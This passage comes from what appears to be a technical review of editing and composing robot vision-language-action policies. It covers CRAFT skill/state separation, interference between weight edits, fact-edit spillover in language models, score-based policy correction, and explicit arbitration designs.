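π0.5 completed about half of the new combinations without any blending. In another 38% of trials, it completed a familiar task with the right object. For example, when told to put the wine bottle on the stove, it put the bottle on the rack. The paper attributes such failures to a "vision shortcut", in which the policy guesses the task from the camera image and largely ignores the instruction.

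Its remedy is a training method called CRAFT. Suppose the demonstrations show a blue cube being placed on a blue plate and a green cube on a green plate, but never a blue cube on a green plate. CRAFT takes an image from the blue demonstration and changes the plate named in the instruction from blue to green. No demonstration shows the correct movement for this image and instruction, and the movement from the green demonstration may not work because the arm starts from a different position.

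CRAFT therefore separates what the robot should be doing from where things are. It adds two groups of inputs to the vision-language model. One group reads the images and the instruction and produces a skill representation, z_skill. The other reads only the images and produces a state representation, z_state. The action expert receives nothing else from the vision-language model. Training then takes the skill representation from the changed instruction and the state representation from a demonstration r of the required skill, and minimises

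$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(x_r,t;\,z_{\text{state},r},\,\tilde z_{\text{skill}})-u_r\big\rVert^2$$

Here x_r is the demonstration's noisy action at noise level t, u_r is the correct velocity, and v_θ is the action expert's prediction. The error is small only if the changed instruction produces a skill representation that works in a real example of placing something on the green plate.

A related term covers changes to a later step. If the robot is still picking up the blue cube, changing the destination shouldn't affect its current movement. The combination of the two terms mattered a great deal. With π0.5, success on new combinations of two skills was 0.4% when training used only changes to later steps, 14.7% when it used only changes to the current step, and 84.2% when it used both. (A further term in all three versions trains skill representations to be interchangeable between demonstrations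 of the same skill.)

The paper compared CRAFT with ordinary fine-tuning, and with training on the separate skills and running them in sequence. The table gives success on new combinations. The tasks with two skills are to pick up a cube and place it on a plate, and those with three skills add pressing a button:

| Policy and task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Skills in sequence | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
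| π0.5, two skills | 8.4% | 25.7% | 84.2% |
| π0, two skills | 2.8% | 12.7% | 64.3% |
| GR00T N1.7, two skills | 1.1% | 13.1% | 72.1% |
| π0.5, three skills | 0.7% | 5.8% | 62.6% |
| π0, three skills | 0.3% | 0.3% | 40.7% |
| GR00T N1.7, three skills | 1.1% | 2.0% | 31.9% |

These scores are somewhat inflated because the paper chose each method's best checkpoint using the same trials it reports. This can't explain gaps as large as 76 percentage points, though ordinary fine-tuning is also a weak baseline for π0.5. A lighter version that used LoRA for the vision-language model reached 46.3% with two skills. On a real arm, CRAFT raised π0.5's success on new combinations from 9 to 43 out of 60 trials. On familiar combinations, π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with or without CRAFT.

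CRAFT needs full training, a fixed order of steps and demonstrations of every skill, so it isn't composition by a fixed operation. But its parts can replace one another. Swapping in the skill representation from another demonstration of the same skill changed the planned action by only 4% on average, while one from a different skill changed it much more.

This also gives an editor a convenient place to change which skill the robot performs, but it doesn't show how to correct a fault within a skill, such as a grip that is too loose.

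### Edits that do not add up

Successful edits can also be hard to combine. Suppose two edits change the same weights. Edit A should raise a unit's output by 2 when its input is (1, 0), and edit B should lower it by 5 when its input is (0.6, 0.8). The smallest weight changes that achieve this separately are (2, 0) for A and (−3, −4) for B.

Adding them gives (−1, −4). The output for A's input now falls by 1 when it should rise by 2, and the output for B's input falls by 3.8 when it should fall by 5. In general, if k_A and k_B are the inputs and v_A and v_B the intended changes, the result at A's input is

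$$k_A(\Delta W_A+\Delta W_B)=v_A+\frac{k_A\cdot k_B}{\lVert k_B\rVert^2}\,v_B$$

The second term is the interference, which is zero only if the inputs are at right angles. Solving for both edits together gives (2, −7.75), which meets both targets. But this change is larger than either separate edit, and calculating it requires the inputs and intended changes for both, not just the finished edits.

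Abbas and Seraj found that adding a second edit could make a policy less successful, even when they calculated the second edit with the first already in place. With only its vision-language model edited, π0.5 succeeded in 55 of 64 held-out episodes of the cube-and-banana task. When they added an edit to the action expert, calculated for this edited model, successes fell to 43.

Tests on recorded decisions had suggested the opposite. The pair of edits removed all 21 early releases without changing the other recorded decisions, and it matched the explicit instruction's effect on the action expert more closely than either edit did alone. The damage appeared mainly later in the task. The cube reached the bowl in 56 episodes, down from 60, but the policy finished the task in only 77% of those episodes, down from 92%. Both edits came from examples in which the robot was holding the cube, so a good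 match on those examples didn't guarantee good behaviour with the banana.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that an intervention supports conclusions only about the conditions and outcomes tested. The drop from 55 to 43 also comes from a single comparison. It is statistically significant but about the smallest difference that 64 pairs can reliably detect, so the comparison would be worth repeating.

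Edits can also compete for the same units. Coelho and Solowjow's repairs each take two of π0.5's six nearly unused units, so there is probably room for only three, though they didn't test this. More might fit if an editor used busier units, but that could disrupt existing behaviour. Repairs that use separate units could still conflict if they responded to the same situation, because the network has no mechanism for selecting one and the arm would receive the sum of both corrections.

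Tasks can also share units from the start. Two of Abbas and Seraj's blind editors, working on different tasks, found the same two units that respond to the word "left". One editor strengthened the effect of these units for the mustard bottle, and the arm then usually went to the left-hand bin. The other editor, working on the cube, found that "left" moved the arm diagonally, so the cube ended up behind the bowl. Strengthening "left" for the bottle might therefore make the cube's path worse, but nobody tested the bottle edit on the cube task.

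### Facts that spill over and facts that combine

Task vectors can often be added together successfully in language models, but edits to individual facts frequently interfere. Even with MEMIT, which can make thousands of edits, a new fact can displace other facts about the same subject. For instance, if an edit changes the Space Needle's location to Paris, the model may also answer "Paris" when asked who designed the building.

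Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, measured how often this happens in three language models edited with MEMIT. On questions about a different property of the same subject, the models ranked the newly inserted answer above the correct one 2–6% of the time before editing and 70–75% after. On questions about the same property of a *different* subject, the rate rose much less, from 10–16% to 18–21%.

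The same kinds of edit can nevertheless combine well with what the model already knows. Ye's group asked questions that required two facts, such as which river flows through the city where the Space Needle stands. They worded the questions as an ordinary user would in a chat and didn't tell the model to reason step by step. After a ROME edit, Qwen3.5-9B's answers scored 65.8 out of 100 for agreement with the new fact, up from 6.4. Another language model graded the answers, and human ratings agreed closely.

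Most scores were all or nothing, with 57% of answers getting full marks and 24% getting zero. In 81% of the correct answers, the model worked through the two facts in order. Ye and colleagues describe this as a procedure that looks up one fact and uses the result to look up the next. The edit has to change only the first lookup, because the model already has the rest. In the example, once the model has written "Paris", it can use what it has learned about Paris.

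An edit can therefore combine with other knowledge without being local. ROME's edits to the same model also caused spillover on 67% of questions about other properties of the subject. π0 is in a weaker position because it turns an instruction directly into movement, with no written intermediate result that could carry a correction from one step to the next.

### Changing a policy by adding a score

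Composition can sometimes replace direct editing. In *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, Mishra and Manchester (2026) change the behaviour of a trained diffusion policy without inspecting its internals, by adding a score they calculate directly from demonstrations.

For a noisy action a and an observation z, this score points from a towards a weighted average of the demonstrated actions aᵢ. Leaving out a scaling factor and some extra smoothing, it is

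$$s(a\mid z)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big(\sum_i w_i\,a_i-a\Big),\qquad w_i\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert a-a_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{\lVert z-z_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\Big)$$

Here σ is the noise level, zᵢ is what the robot observed in demonstration i, and h sets how close two situations must be to count as similar. If two demonstrated actions are equally close to a, but one comes from the same situation and the other from a situation 2h away, their weights are 88% and 12%. In one test, preparing the data took half a second, while training a neural diffusion policy took more than four hours.

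To change a trained policy, Mishra and Manchester calculate this score once from all the demonstrations and once from only those that show the wanted behaviour. They then add the difference, multiplied by a strength β:

$$s_{\text{new}}=s_{\text{trained}}+\beta\,\big(s_{\text{wanted}}-s_{\text{all}}\big)$$

They tested this on a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The robot was supposed to move clockwise near the head of the T. The trained policy scored 0.90 but didn't follow this rule. A policy built only from suitable demonstrations followed it and scored 0.79. The trained policy with the added scores also followed it and scored 0.88.

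The formula also helps keep the change local. If all the demonstrations near the current situation show the wanted behaviour, the two calculated scores are about equal and cancel, so the trained policy acts as before. This doesn't require understanding the network's weights. But the trained policy still has the original fault, which returns as soon as someone removes the added scores.

A second experiment used demonstrations to fill a gap in a policy's training. A neural policy trained only with the block on the left scored 0.36, and a calculated policy based only on examples with the block on the right scored 0.33. The combined policy, which compares the current observation with each policy's data and relies more on the policy with better coverage, scored 0.58. This is still far below the 0.90 that the trained policy scored in the previous experiment, so adding demonstrations this way did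 not work as well as training on all the data.

These experiments used object positions, not camera images. Each image contains so many numbers that nearly all images are about equally far apart, so the weights are uninformative unless something first reduces each image to a few useful features.

*Same Scene, Different Task* applied a similar formula to VLAs, amplifying the difference between a policy given the instruction and one given only the images. This raised the success rate of the LoRA version of π0.5 on new combinations of two skills from 46.3% to 66.5%. With π0, the success rate never rose above 7%. Amplifying the instruction's effect can't help much if the policy barely responds to it.

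### Designs that keep both properties

A policy is easier to combine and edit if its parts are separate, but giving them separate names isn't enough. In the comparison with CRAFT, the skills that ran in sequence were trained on separate segments, and a simple rule based on the gripper switched between them. They succeeded at least 99% of the time on familiar combinations but at most 26% of the time on new ones. One likely reason is that "place it on the green plate" had only appeared with a green cube in the gripper, so the skill could depend on the cube's colour, which should have been irrelevant.

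Stable interfaces help remove such dependence by fixing what one part passes to another, so that either part can change without changing the other. Written words serve as the interface for a language model that answers one step at a time, and frozen action layers serve as the interface for the merged experts in PolicyWeave. In the automata of Araki's group, someone can retrain a driving skill without changing the plan, as long as the skill still ends in the same place.

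The delivery robot's rule lists need a better interface too. If a list could return "no preference" instead of always choosing a direction, a designer could join the two as follows:

- If there is an obstacle, stop.
- Otherwise, if the battery is low, dock.
- Otherwise, go in the direction of the current delivery.

This order is explicit arbitration, a visible rule for which part takes control. It also limits what an edit can affect. Changing the docking rule can't alter what the robot does at an obstacle, so tests can focus on situations with a clear path. But ten rules make 45 pairs that might conflict, and the designer has to check that the order is right for each pair.

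Arbitration also depends on identifying the situation correctly. MergeVLA failed completely on one group of tasks when its router misidentified the task, although the skills hadn't changed. Someone could find this kind of failure in a log of the router's choices and correct the router without changing the skills.
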